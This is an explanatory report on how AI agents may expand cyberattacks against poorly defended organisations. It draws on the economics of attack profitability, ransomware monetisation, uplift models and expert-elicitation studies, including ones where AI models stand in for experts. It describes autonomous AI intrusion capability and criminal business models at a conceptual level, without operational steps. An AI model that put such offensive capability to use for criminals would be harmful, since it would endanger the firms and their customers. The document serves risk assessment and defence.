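# AI-enabled cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations

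## Background: poorly defended and hardened targets

An AI-enabled cyberattack is one in which an AI model does some or all of the work a human intruder would otherwise do. The model may only draft a deceptive email, or it may run most of the operation. A cyber-capable agent is an AI model with tools, such as a command line and an internet connection, that can carry out several steps of an intrusion without a person directing each one.

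How much harm such an agent can do depends a good deal on how well its target is defended. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's model could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own, once someone had given it access to the network. AISI drew no conclusion about well-defended systems, because its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Yet OpenAI defines its "High" level of cyber capability partly by success against well-defended systems, as the security company Irregular paraphrases it in *Offense at Scale*.

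Suppose an AI agent cannot defeat a bank's defences but can break into thousands of small firms. Testing the agent only against the bank would miss the threat to those firms. However, the number of victims alone does not determine how much harm AI will do over the next few years, because one bank may have more to lose than all of those firms together.

### What lets an intruder in

A vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system that an attacker can use to get in or do damage. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sorts vulnerabilities by origin in its white paper *Common cyber attacks* (2016). Some are flaws, or mistakes in the design or code. Others are features that work as intended but that an intruder can misuse. Many come from the people who run the system, for instance when an administrator leaves a default password in place.

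When a software maker learns of a flaw, it issues a fix as an update, also called a patch. A flaw with no patch is a zero-day. Once the patch is out, the flaw becomes a known vulnerability, and attackers who want to use it have to find systems whose owners have not updated them, as NCSC explains in a later assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. Attackers can find many such systems. In 2017, a malicious program called WannaCry locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded payment, about two months after Microsoft had issued the patch (Murphy and Stone, 2025, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*).

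An intruder with a stolen credential can log in without exploiting a flaw in the system. A credential is what a person uses to prove they are allowed to use a system, most often a username and password. Criminals collect credentials by phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into giving their passwords away, or with malicious programs that copy saved passwords from an infected machine.

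Multi-factor authentication makes a stolen password less useful by requiring two or more different kinds of proof: something the user knows (a password), has (a phone or a security key) or is (a fingerprint). In an example from *Multi-Factor Authentication*, by the US standards agency NIST, a business owner falls for an email that seems to come from an accounting software provider and types a username and password into a fake website. The criminal's login fails because the real account also requires a security key, which the criminal does not have. Some second factors, such as one-time codes, are weaker because a criminal who can trick someone into revealing a password can often get the code the same way.

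### How an intrusion turns into money

Criminals who break into an organisation's systems still need a way to make money from that access. The best-known way is ransomware, in which they extort the victim by locking its data, threatening to publish it, or both. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape. How encryption, proxies and AI are expanding cybercrime* (2026), a review of cybercrime by the EU's police agency, describes a shift from locking data to threatening to publish it. Companies have become better at coping with the loss of files, and many victims are now more willing to pay to keep stolen data private than to recover locked data.

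Other criminals commit fraud. In business email compromise, they hijack or impersonate a company's email account, typically to persuade a customer or a bookkeeper to pay a bill into the wrong bank account. Intruders can also sell the card numbers, personal records and passwords they steal, and initial access brokers break into networks and sell the access to somebody else. One theft can therefore hurt the same victim several times, as Europol notes of stolen payment data in *Organised crime online*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol Says Criminal Demand for Data is “Skyrocketing”* describes how the trade sustains itself, as criminals use stolen passwords to get into accounts that hold more passwords.

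This division of labour lowers the skill that any one criminal needs. In ransomware-as-a-service, a core group supplies its partners with the malicious software, a site for publishing stolen files and help with negotiations, in return for a share of each ransom. Europol reports that the partners of one leading group, Qilin, keep 80 to 85 per cent. Someone whose only skill is breaking into systems can make a living this way, and presumably so can someone who uses an AI agent to break in.

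Victims of a cyberattack can lose far more than the criminals earn. According to Murphy and Stone, WannaCry caused more than $4 billion in economic losses, while only about $250,000 reached the attackers' Bitcoin address. That case is extreme, and the attackers' motive remains unclear. But a company that has to close for a week after an ordinary ransomware attack also loses money that no criminal receives.

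The terms "incident" and "breach" recur in statistics on cyberattacks. An incident is any event that compromises a system or its data. A breach is an incident in which someone has confirmed that data was open to outsiders. An attack that locks a firm's files without copying them is an incident but may not be a breach, so a count of breaches can miss it.

### Weakness belongs to the system, whoever owns it

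A poorly defended target is a system that attackers can break into through known weaknesses, such as missing updates or stolen passwords, whatever the size of its owner. A hardened target is a system whose owner updates it, monitors it and has staff to defend it, so that breaking in takes rare skill or an unknown flaw. Many systems fall between the two, and their defences can weaken over time. A server that is fully patched in January may be poorly defended by March if nobody has updated it since. Attack techniques also spread, and the NCSC white paper describes how one that begins with a few experts can become an off-the-shelf tool, sometimes within days of its discovery.

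The gap between poorly defended and hardened targets is wider than it may look, because an intrusion takes several steps. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model an attack as a series of steps that must all succeed. If an attack has five steps, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of working, it succeeds about 33 per cent of the time. At 40 per cent per step, it succeeds about 1 per cent of the time, so halving the chance at every step makes success 32 times rarer. Murray and colleagues call this model a first-order approximation. A real intruder can often retry a failed step, though on a monitored network each retry is another chance for somebody to notice.

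An organisation's size is a partial guide to how well it is defended. A small organisation, meaning a business or public body with little or no security staff, may have nobody whose job it is to install updates. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) writes in *Cyber Guidance for Small Businesses* that few small businesses have the time and expertise to secure servers in their own offices. CISA recommends that they stop running these servers and move email and files to a large cloud provider. If a ten-person firm takes this advice, the provider's engineers look after its mail server. The firm is still responsible for protecting its passwords, because an attacker with a stolen login can open an account even on a well-run service unless the account also requires a second factor.

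Large firms also have neglected systems. In 2017 the credit reporting company Equifax had a security executive, a staffed IT department and regular audits. Murphy and Stone describe how the company received a warning about a serious flaw in March of that year. Staff patched for a few days but missed one old web application. The attack on it began two months later, and Equifax took another 76 days to spot the intruders, who stole records on about 148 million Americans. The company had learned from an audit years earlier that its patching was deficient.

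Some cases from the current wave of AI-run attacks are less dramatic. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, names several large companies among the victims of one campaign. The appliance maker SharkNinja said that the intruder had hit a standalone site that held only product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a reported attack on a website that an outside vendor ran for it. A large company's presence on a list of victims shows that one of its sites was breached, but very little about how well it defends its main network.

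A system that has never been breached is not necessarily hardened. Irregular gives the example of a 50-person software company that faces little risk from expert intruders only because they have more valuable targets. Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organisation" for an organisation of any size that underinvests in security and is slow to fix known problems. They argue that many such organisations have escaped so far because attacking them was not worth anyone's time.

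### Uplift and its three kinds

Whether AI changes this is a question about uplift, the increase in what an attacker achieves with AI compared with the same attacker without it. Murray and colleagues build their estimates of risk from four factors, which in simplified form multiply together:

expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

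They distinguish three kinds of uplift. Volume uplift is an increase in the number of attempted attacks, as when a gang that used to try 50 firms a month tries 500 with the same staff. Efficacy uplift is an increase in the probability that an attempt succeeds, as when the gang still tries 50 firms but gets into five instead of two. Target uplift is a new ability to breach larger or better-defended victims, as when a gang that could only get into corner shops breaks into a hospital group with its own security team.

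Because the factors multiply, modest changes in several of them produce a large change in expected loss. If 100 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, with a 2 per cent success rate and $100,000 of damage per success, the expected annual loss is $10 million. If AI doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3 per cent, the loss triples to $30 million, even though no gang is attacking harder targets.

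Measuring AI's effect on attacks requires a baseline estimate of what attackers would have done without it. Murray and colleagues build theirs largely from records of the years before criminals widely adopted AI, and have experts review it. The comparison becomes harder over time because fewer attackers work without AI and the criminal market also changes for other reasons.

### What would have to be true

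Four conditions would have to hold for the mass exploitation of poorly defended systems to be the main near-term harm. Different kinds of evidence are relevant to each.

1. Many poorly defended systems exist within attackers' reach. Surveys help here, since they ask organisations which protections they have in place, and breach records can show how intruders got in. A survey is only as good as the respondent's knowledge of the firm's own systems, and breach records leave out every break-in that nobody noticed or reported.

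2. AI makes attacks on these systems cheaper or more successful. Researchers can test this directly on a cyber range, a simulated network built for testing attackers or defenders, where they control both the model and the defences. Expert estimates cover things that no range contains, such as how many people will take up crime once it gets easier, but they remain judgements. Documented attacks show what criminals have done with AI, usually without showing how the same people would have fared without it.

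3. Attackers profit. Economic models set out when an attack is worth launching, and police reports and documented cases give some idea of costs and takings. This condition can fail even if the first two hold. Someone still has to pick out the valuable data, negotiate with the victim and launder the payment, and if that work stays slow, ten times as many break-ins need not bring ten times as much extortion.

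4. The total loss exceeds the loss from fewer, larger attacks. Insurance claims are the most direct evidence, because insurers record both claims frequency (the share of policies with a claim in a year) and severity (the average loss per claim). The arithmetic can go either way: 10,000 break-ins at $30,000 each come to $300 million, which a single billion-dollar attack would dwarf. If the question is what AI adds, the sums to compare are the increases over the baseline, since small firms were losing money to criminals long before.

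The fourth condition is the hardest to check. Very large attacks are rare, so a short record may contain none of them. If one happens every 20 years on average, there is about a 77 per cent chance that five years of claims will include none. Sorting losses by the victim's size is also slightly different from sorting them by how well the victim was defended. Equifax would count as a huge loss at a large company, although the attackers got in through an application that somebody had forgotten to patch.

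## The economic argument that cheaper attacks reach smaller targets

Most internet users with weak defences get through a given year unharmed. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains this by comparing the attacker's costs with the returns. An attack that works on one person can still lose money across all the people an attacker has to try. For example, knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally give an attacker access to a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

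The argument that AI will expose small organisations to many more attacks starts from the same accounts. If weak targets have been safe mainly because attacking them was unprofitable, a large enough fall in the cost of attacking removes that protection, even if their defences stay the same.

### When an attack pays

For an attacker who wants money, an attempt is worth making when

probability of success × payoff > cost of the attempt

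A 5 per cent chance of $100,000 is worth $5,000 on average, so an attempt is profitable if it costs $1,000 but not if it costs $10,000. Herley's later article *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* includes every expense in the cost, from finding a suitable victim to turning the break-in into cash, and averages the gain over all attempts, including failures.

Finding a suitable victim is harder than it sounds, because an attacker cannot see from outside who will prove profitable. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats this as a sorting problem. Suppose that a share d of all targets is viable, meaning that an attack on one of them brings a net gain of G, while an attack on anybody else loses its cost, C. Attacking everybody is profitable only if d × G is greater than (1 − d) × C, which rearranges to

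d > C / (G + C)

If 1 per cent of targets are viable, an attacker profits on average only if the gain from a success is more than 99 times the cost of a failure. Cheaper attacks can be profitable when far fewer targets are viable. With a net gain of $5,000 per success, an attacker who loses $1,000 on each failure needs more than one target in six to be viable, while one who loses $100 needs only about one in fifty.

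Attackers who cannot afford to try everybody have to guess which targets are viable, and guessing gets harder as viable targets get rarer. In one of Herley's examples, the attacker ranks a viable target above a non-viable one 90 per cent of the time, and a success gains nine times what a failure costs. When 10 per cent of targets are viable, the most profitable strategy reaches about 82 per cent of them. When 1 per cent are viable, it reaches 34 per cent. A tenfold drop in the number of viable targets therefore reduces the number of victims about 24-fold, because the attacker misses more of the viable targets by limiting attacks on unprofitable ones.

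Cheaper attempts also make a criminal with a small budget less likely to run out of money before the first success. Herley describes an attacker with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in a thousand tries. Even if the attack is very profitable in the long run, there is about a 60 per cent chance that the money runs out before the attacker finds a victim. If each attempt cost $2, the chance would be under 1 per cent. An attacker who can afford thousands of failures can also learn from them which targets to pick next, which Herley thought almost impossible when victims were rare.

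The shortage of capable attackers also limits which organisations are attacked. A crew that can manage 50 attempts a year will choose the 50 most lucrative targets it can find, so a small firm further down the list is safe for now, even if attacking it would be profitable. Irregular calls this constraint "attacker scarcity" and points out that large companies also benefit from it, since they can plan around a limited number of serious attempts.

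### Why weak organisations have mostly escaped

Murphy and Stone argue that trailing-edge organisations have depended on a scarcity of skilled attackers, and they call the result a form of "security by obscurity". Before AI, people had to carry out many of the steps in an intrusion, from choosing the target to navigating an unfamiliar network. Relatively few people had the skills, and many of them could earn a comfortable living writing software. The police also caught some of the people behind the most damaging attacks, sometimes when they travelled abroad.

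Under those conditions a company could neglect its security and rarely suffer for it. Murphy and Stone suspect that managers spend according to the damage they expect. That would explain why only 32 per cent of UK businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and why companies tend to raise their security budgets sharply after a successful attack. Neglect can be a reasonable gamble for the company, if not for the customers whose data it holds. But the risk depends on the attackers' costs, which the company does not control.

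Murphy and Stone's argument that skilled labour was the main limit on attacks is somewhat indirect. They observe many vulnerable companies and relatively few damaging attacks, and infer that there were too few attackers to exploit all the targets. A shortage of ways to collect the money would produce much the same pattern, and AI might do less to relieve that shortage.

### What AI changes for the attacker

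The most direct change is that attacks need less human supervision. If an agent can run an intrusion by itself, one person can oversee many at once. Murphy and Stone think this matters most when a large number of targets become available together, for instance when criminals publish a batch of stolen passwords.

The number of attackers also grows, because an agent can supply knowledge that newcomers lack. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), compares these newcomers to the "script kiddies" of earlier decades, who ran hacking tools that other people had written. Schneier adds that long training usually instils a moral code along with the skill. People who get the ability without the training may feel less bound by one.

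Murphy and Stone also expect it to become harder to work out who was behind an attack. Investigators rely partly on a group's habits, such as which code it reuses, what hours it works and how it names its files. An AI agent can write new code and work at any hour. They concede that defenders will develop new methods in time, so the attackers' advantage may be temporary.

AI may also raise the chance that an attempt succeeds. When a software maker announces a flaw, attackers have usually needed time to work out how to exploit it. Murphy and Stone expect AI to shorten that delay and to speed up the search for systems that are still exposed. A firm that takes two months to install an update may have escaped attack when attackers were also slow. If attackers need only days, it is exposed for most of those two months.

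An attacker pays some costs only once, however many victims there are. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, put this into a simple equation:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and developing the attack

Criminals have concentrated on popular software because a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. They have also had to choose between sending the same crude attack to millions of people and spending weeks on an attack against a single bank. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could make it affordable to attack obscure software and to tailor attacks to many victims at once.

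The argument does not require the model to be reliable or as good as a human expert. If a tenth of the attempts fail because the model hallucinated a flaw, the attacker loses about a tenth of the value. An attacker with thousands of potential targets can tolerate an error rate that would rule a model out for running a power station.

### When both sides invest more

Defenders can use AI as well, so it matters what happens when both sides step up their efforts. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, model a contest in which an attacker and a defender search the same software for flaws. The attacker can use any flaw that the defender has missed. Let N be the total number of flaws, A the number the attacker finds and D the number the defender finds. As long as neither side has found them all, on average

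usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose a system has 100 flaws. If the attacker and the defender each find 10, they will mostly find different ones, and the attacker can expect 9 that still work. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. At 90 each the number falls back to 9, and at 100 it is zero. Growing investment on both sides first helps the attacker, who exploits gaps in the defender's coverage, and later helps the defender, who eventually closes nearly all of them.

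Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that no new flaws appear during the search. If both sides used similar AI tools and tended to find the same flaws, defenders would do better than these figures suggest. But defenders also have to find flaws faster than programmers introduce them, or they will never reach the part of the curve that favours them.

The result depends on the defender's effort rising with the attacker's. If the defender still finds 10 flaws while the attacker goes from finding 10 to finding 100, the number of usable flaws rises from 9 to 90, and further investment never comes to favour the defender. This is why Murphy and Stone think the debate over whether AI favours offence or defence has little bearing on trailing-edge organisations, which were already doing little to respond.

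The model is also hard to apply to these organisations because Garfinkel and Dafoe's "defender" is everybody with an interest in fixing the software, including the company that makes it. That company could find all 100 flaws and issue a patch for each. A customer who installed none of the patches would still have all 100 flaws, and attackers could now read about each one.

Murphy and Stone think most of the help AI offers defenders faces the same obstacle. AI lets software makers write fixes faster, but many attacks succeed long after a fix is available. An AI tool that inventories a company's machines might have found the application that Equifax overlooked, but somebody would still have had to buy the tool, connect it to an old and unusual network, and act on what it found. Poorly defended organisations do benefit when their suppliers use AI to ship safer software, once the updates reach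 them.

Most companies will presumably respond after a bad enough attack, but Murphy and Stone worry about how long that will take. Replacing old systems can take years, and if thousands of firms try to hire security staff in the same year, there will not be enough candidates.

A more hopeful result comes from Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, who finds that a modest number of extra defences can offset a huge increase in attacks. If a target has n independent defences, each of which fails with probability p, and attackers make N independent attempts, then

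chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If each defence fails 43 per cent of the time, a figure Lohn uses, a target with two defences has an 87 per cent chance of being breached in ten attempts, while a target with ten defences has a 0.2 per cent chance. If the number of attempts rises to a thousand, the risk to the target with ten defences rises to about 19 per cent. Adding six more defences brings it back below 0.2 per cent.

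A company with a security team can add six defences, even if staff complain about them. A small firm with little more than a password has little protection under the formula. Real defences are also less independent than those in the model, since one stolen administrator's password may get an intruder past several of them.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. They show how a fall in cost changes which firms are worth attacking.

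| | Large firms | Medium firms | Small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Payoff from a success | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected payoff per attempt | $20,000 | $5,000 | $500 |

When an attempt costs $10,000, only the 1,000 large firms are worth attacking. At $1,000, the medium firms are worth attacking too, which brings the total to 11,000 targets. At $100, adding the small firms brings it to 111,000. The total rises even though no firm's defences have got worse and attackers are no more likely to succeed.

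If attackers tried every firm once, they would break into 20 large firms, 500 medium ones and 10,000 small ones. Small firms would make up 95 per cent of the victims but supply only $50 million of the $120 million in takings, or about 42 per cent. So even if the argument holds completely, most of the criminals' money would come from medium and large firms.

Now suppose the attacker must spend another $4,500 to turn each successful breach into money. A breach of a small firm then nets $500 instead of $5,000, so an attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success is worth $50 on average. That is less than the $100 cost of the attempt, so the 100,000 small firms are again not worth attacking. An attempt on a medium firm loses little of its value and is still worth $4,775.

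Cheaper break-ins could make small firms worth attacking again, because any attempt that costs less than $50 would be profitable. But if collecting the money cost more than $5,000, attacking small firms would lose money even if breaking in were free. Once break-ins are very cheap, whether small firms are worth attacking depends largely on the cost of collecting.

### The cost of collecting the money

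Well before the current AI models appeared, Herley doubted that cybercrime was an easy way to make money. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* describes how banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them. Thieves therefore need money mules, who receive the stolen funds and pass them on by an irreversible method. A mule can handle one or two transfers before the payments start to bounce. Herley concludes that the supply of mules, not of stolen passwords, limited the trade.

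Ransomware gangs avoid the risk of a bank reversing the transfer by demanding cryptocurrency. They still have to persuade the victim to pay, and they have to launder the proceeds and avoid prison.

Recent figures are consistent with a bottleneck at this stage. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, cites data from the company Darkweb IQ that put the average price criminals pay for access to a victim's network at about $1,400 in 2023 and $439 in 2026. Darkweb IQ described an oversupply. A gang that wants more victims can apparently buy access to them quite cheaply.

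Ransom income has not kept pace with the number of attacks. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports estimates from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Claimed attacks rose by 50 per cent in 2025, while the total paid fell by 8 per cent to $820 million. The share of victims who paid was 28.8 per cent, down from 78.9 per cent in 2022. SC Media's *Ransomware incidence spike met with plummeting payment rates* says the 2025 total may still rise to $900 million as Chainalysis identifies more payments. That would be roughly the same as the 2024 total.

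That hurts the gangs but helps the victims only a little, because a firm that refuses to pay may still lose a week's business and have its files published. The bottleneck protects firms only if criminals who don't get paid eventually give up, and they can keep trying for a long time if attempts cost almost nothing.

Attackers might also spend their cheaper labour on richer victims. If a gang in the invented example could negotiate with only 50 victims a year, it would do best to take the 20 large firms it can break into, fill the other 30 places with medium ones, and leave the small firms alone however easy they were. SC Media reports that the median ransom payment rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,565 in 2025, amid more focused attacks on large organisations such as Jaguar Land Rover and Marks & Spencer. This is not conclusive evidence that attackers are moving to larger victims, because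 the median would also rise if small victims stopped paying. For ransomware, the modelling by Murray and colleagues tends to support the opposite shift, with more attackers going after small enterprises and little change in the number going after large ones.

How long the bottleneck lasts depends on whether AI can do the collecting too. Carlini and colleagues think it can do some of it. A gang cannot afford to have somebody read a small firm's files when the ransom is $5,000, but a model might do so cheaply and set the demand according to what it found. That would lower the cost of collecting and could raise the payoff. In the invented example, cutting the cost of collecting from $4,500 to $2,000 would make an attempt on a small firm worth $300, so at $100 per attempt all 100,000 would be profitable to attack again.

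Laundering money and avoiding arrest look harder to automate. Murphy and Stone expect AI to hide who carried out an intrusion, which should make some criminals bolder. But investigators can also trace the payments, even when the intrusion itself is disguised.

### Whether attackers hold back on purpose

Some people instead think there are few damaging attacks because attackers hold back, since doing too much harm would force a government to come after them. If that were the main reason, cheaper attacks might not change much.

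Murphy and Stone reply that such restraint needs some coordination, which gets harder as more people become able to attack, and that attackers cannot tell in advance how much damage they will do. In 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, led to panic buying of petrol across the southern United States. The group allegedly responsible then denied that it had meant to cause such disruption.

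The point about coordination is weaker if criminals hold back out of individual caution, since a criminal can fear arrest without making any agreement with others. But fear of governments doesn't explain well why small firms in particular have been left alone. Few governments will mount an international manhunt over an attack on a ten-person company, so a gang that wanted to avoid attention would have good reason to choose victims of about that size.

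## Expert estimates of AI uplift against small and large organisations

The economic argument predicts which way attackers will move but not how far. Murray and colleagues, in a project led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, tried to quantify this by applying their four-factor model to nine attack scenarios. In two of them, the same kind of gang carries out the same kind of ransomware attack, against smaller firms in one and larger firms in the other.

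The finding that AI draws more attackers to small firms, with little change for large ones, fits the economic argument. However, human experts gave estimates only for small firms, and the estimates for large firms came from an AI model playing the part of the experts.

### The baseline without AI

The nine scenarios range from a lone amateur who diverts company payments by email to a state agency that steals weapon designs. The others involve data theft with bought passwords, sales of access, attacks that knock websites offline, ransomware, and sabotage of electricity companies. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that were already common and that they expected AI to help with. Their totals would not include kinds of attack that nobody has tried yet.

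Each scenario starts with an estimate of the yearly loss if attackers did not use AI. The one for ransomware against small firms shows how much guesswork this involves. Murray and colleagues assume that about 700 partners work with the main ransomware groups, and that about 200 of these are crews of ten or so people. They then assume that 80 of the crews go after firms of the right size, that 32 of those both lock and steal data, and that about ten of those get in through flaws in internet-facing software. Each crew makes 200 attempts a year, 6.4 per cent of attempts succeed, and a success costs the victim about $0.8 million:

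10 crews × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

They estimate that there could be anywhere from one to 40 crews. The cost per victim consists of about $650,000 for recovery and lost business and $165,000 in ransom, which is an average across all victims, 30 per cent of whom pay. About four-fifths of the estimated loss therefore does not go to the criminals.

A "small" firm in this scenario has 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10 million to $50 million. Murray and colleagues also assume that it mostly gets basic security right, although it may install some updates late. The model doesn't cover a ten-person business with nobody to look after its server.

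### From test scores to losses

To estimate what AI adds, Murray and colleagues described the capability of the attackers' AI using two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws that people had reported to software makers for a reward. The researchers ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and asked experts questions of this form: if an attacker had an AI model that could solve every task up to this one, what would be the chance of getting into the victim's network? The answers for increasingly difficult tasks give a curve relating test score to risk.

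The benchmark tasks are sometimes only weakly related to the crimes. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, so Murray and colleagues tied the chance of a ransom payment to Cybench, partly because some of its puzzles involve encryption. Real AI systems also don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench system the researchers knew of had solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113, so the researchers treated the system as if it had solved the 14 easiest tasks, whose ranks add up to 105, though it had solved two of those 14.

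Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached took part in the human study. Each gave 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay in between. The experts then discussed their disagreements in an online workshop and made all the estimates again. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's later account of the project, puts the cost of this one scenario at $10,000 and the time at eight weeks.

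For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompting it to answer as five different specialists, including a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which turns ranges of estimates into a range of losses by repeatedly drawing random values. In each round, a computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. Each round uses only one expert's ranges because averaging each factor across the experts first would hide the high losses implied by the estimates of someone who is pessimistic about every factor.

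### How much AI adds

Two ratios compare attackers who have AI with the same attackers at the baseline:

efficacy uplift = probability of success with AI ÷ probability of success without AI

volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker, with AI) ÷ (attackers × attempts per attacker, without AI)

Murray and colleagues calculate both at two levels of capability: the best AI of October 2025, and a hypothetical AI that solves every task in the benchmarks. The table gives the most likely values for ransomware against small firms. The figures with AI come from the simulated experts.

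| | No AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per crew per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Chance of running malicious software there | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Chance of spreading to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
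| Chance of locking the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

Multiplying these values gives a rough estimate of the uplift. Attackers make about 1.3 times as many attempts with the best AI of October 2025, and about 2.2 times as many with the hypothetical AI. Most of this increase comes from extra crews. The gains at each of the five technical steps are modest, but together they raise the chance of success about 1.6-fold with the October 2025 AI and 2.1-fold with the hypothetical AI. The chance that the victim pays barely changes, as one would expect if collecting the money is the bottleneck.

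The uncertainty is much larger than these differences. For this one scenario, 90 per cent of the simulated annual totals lie between about $9 million and $1.7 billion with the AI of October 2025, and between $30 million and $2.9 billion with the hypothetical AI.

The human experts' discussion explains some of the disagreement. Several thought the hardest part of becoming a ransomware group's partner was not technical. LockBit, once the leading group, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims take a threat more seriously when it comes from a group they have heard of. Others expected new gangs to form without joining an existing group, especially in countries where the police are weak. The experts agreed that AI could save gangs a lot of time but were unsure whether gangs would want to attack more often, since that would attract attention.

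According to the workshop, ransomware groups often buy access to a network and then choose a crew to suit it, assigning their better crews to better-defended victims. Some experts expected AI to help the weaker crews most. If so, and if groups kept matching crews to victims this way, poorly defended firms would be affected first.

The estimated loss with the AI of October 2025 was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for a lone amateur sending deceptive emails. Volume uplift was largest in that scenario and in data theft with bought passwords, which both involve small and medium-sized victims. But neither scenario has a counterpart with large victims, so the uplift may come from the type of attack and have little to do with the victims' size.

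### Small firms and large firms

Murray and colleagues, who have no formula for target uplift, look for it by pairing scenarios that differ in the size of the victim and comparing how many attackers there are and how many attacks succeed each year.

In the ransomware pair, the attackers are crews of about ten people with about $1 million in resources. The large firms have revenue of $250 million to $1 billion and better security than the small ones. As AI improves, the estimated number of attackers rises for small firms and hardly changes for large ones. Successful attacks rise much more against small firms than against large ones, where the increase is modest. Murray and colleagues conclude that there is no clear sign of target uplift. On these estimates, AI mostly lets crews carry out more of the attacks they were already making on smaller firms.

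Since the large firms are also the better-defended ones, the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of weak security.

A bigger rise in successful attacks also does not necessarily mean a bigger rise in losses. The crews in these scenarios seek an average ransom of about $100,000 from a small firm and $1 million from a large one, so ten extra payments from small firms equal one from a large firm. The two scenarios are also modelled separately, so if a crew chose richer victims because it could handle only a few negotiations a year, the small-firm model would not show the loss of attackers.

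The other pair concerns state-backed sabotage of electricity companies, and its results are less consistent. The number of attackers rises more for the large target, mainly between the October 2025 AI and the hypothetical AI, but successful attacks rise more for the small one. Murray and colleagues think the growing interest in large targets may be a case of target uplift.

This pair provides little evidence about ordinary small organisations. The "small" electricity company has about 500,000 customers and revenue of $1 billion to $2 billion, so it is bigger than the "large" firm in the ransomware pair. Its attackers also want to cause blackouts rather than make money, so they have no reason to move to smaller victims when attacks get cheaper.

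### How far to trust the comparison

The estimates for large firms contain an odd result. With the AI of October 2025, the expected loss from ransomware against large firms falls below the baseline, as if AI made the gangs worse at their work. Some of the simulated experts' written reasons do say this, on the grounds that AI tools can mislead their users and get in the way. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they calculate an average from three numbers:

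average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If the baseline runs from 1 to 40 crews, with 10 the most likely, the average is 13.5. If a simulated expert then raises the most likely value to 11 but gives a narrow range of 8 to 14, the average falls to 11, so the model records a decrease where the expert predicted an increase. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts often narrowed the ranges this way, but not how much of the gap between small and large firms this explains. The narrowing could make AI's effect on large firms look smaller than the simulated experts predicted.

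The simulated experts' estimates also differed from the human experts' where the two could be compared. For ransomware against small firms, their probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average, but their figures for attackers, attempts and damage were up to 70 per cent lower. Because these factors are multiplied together, the human experts predicted an increase in total loss that was in some cases more than ten times what the simulated experts predicted.

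The human figure may still be wrong. The average of the human results is higher than at least three-quarters of the individual results because a few very high ones pull it up. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. In a group of nine, one or two such answers can noticeably change the average.

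*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) repeated the small-firm study with other AI models in place of the experts. Fritz had also worked on the original study. The simulated panels, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, again came close to the human median on probabilities but diverged from it on the number of attackers and attempts. At the higher levels of capability, Claude Opus 4.1 predicted more uplift in these numbers than GPT-5.1 did. Changing the underlying model made more difference than changing the specialist it was playing, so five specialists played by one model amount to considerably fewer than five independent opinions.

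Lorenz and Fritz also traced one disagreement to the wording of the question. The briefing listed an average payment of $550,000 and, separately, a 30 per cent chance that a victim pays. Most simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000. When they asked explicitly for the amount paid by victims who pay, GPT-5.1 came within 6 per cent of the human median at every level. This is encouraging for the method, but Lorenz and Fritz reran only the small-firm scenario, so they did not test the comparison with large firms.

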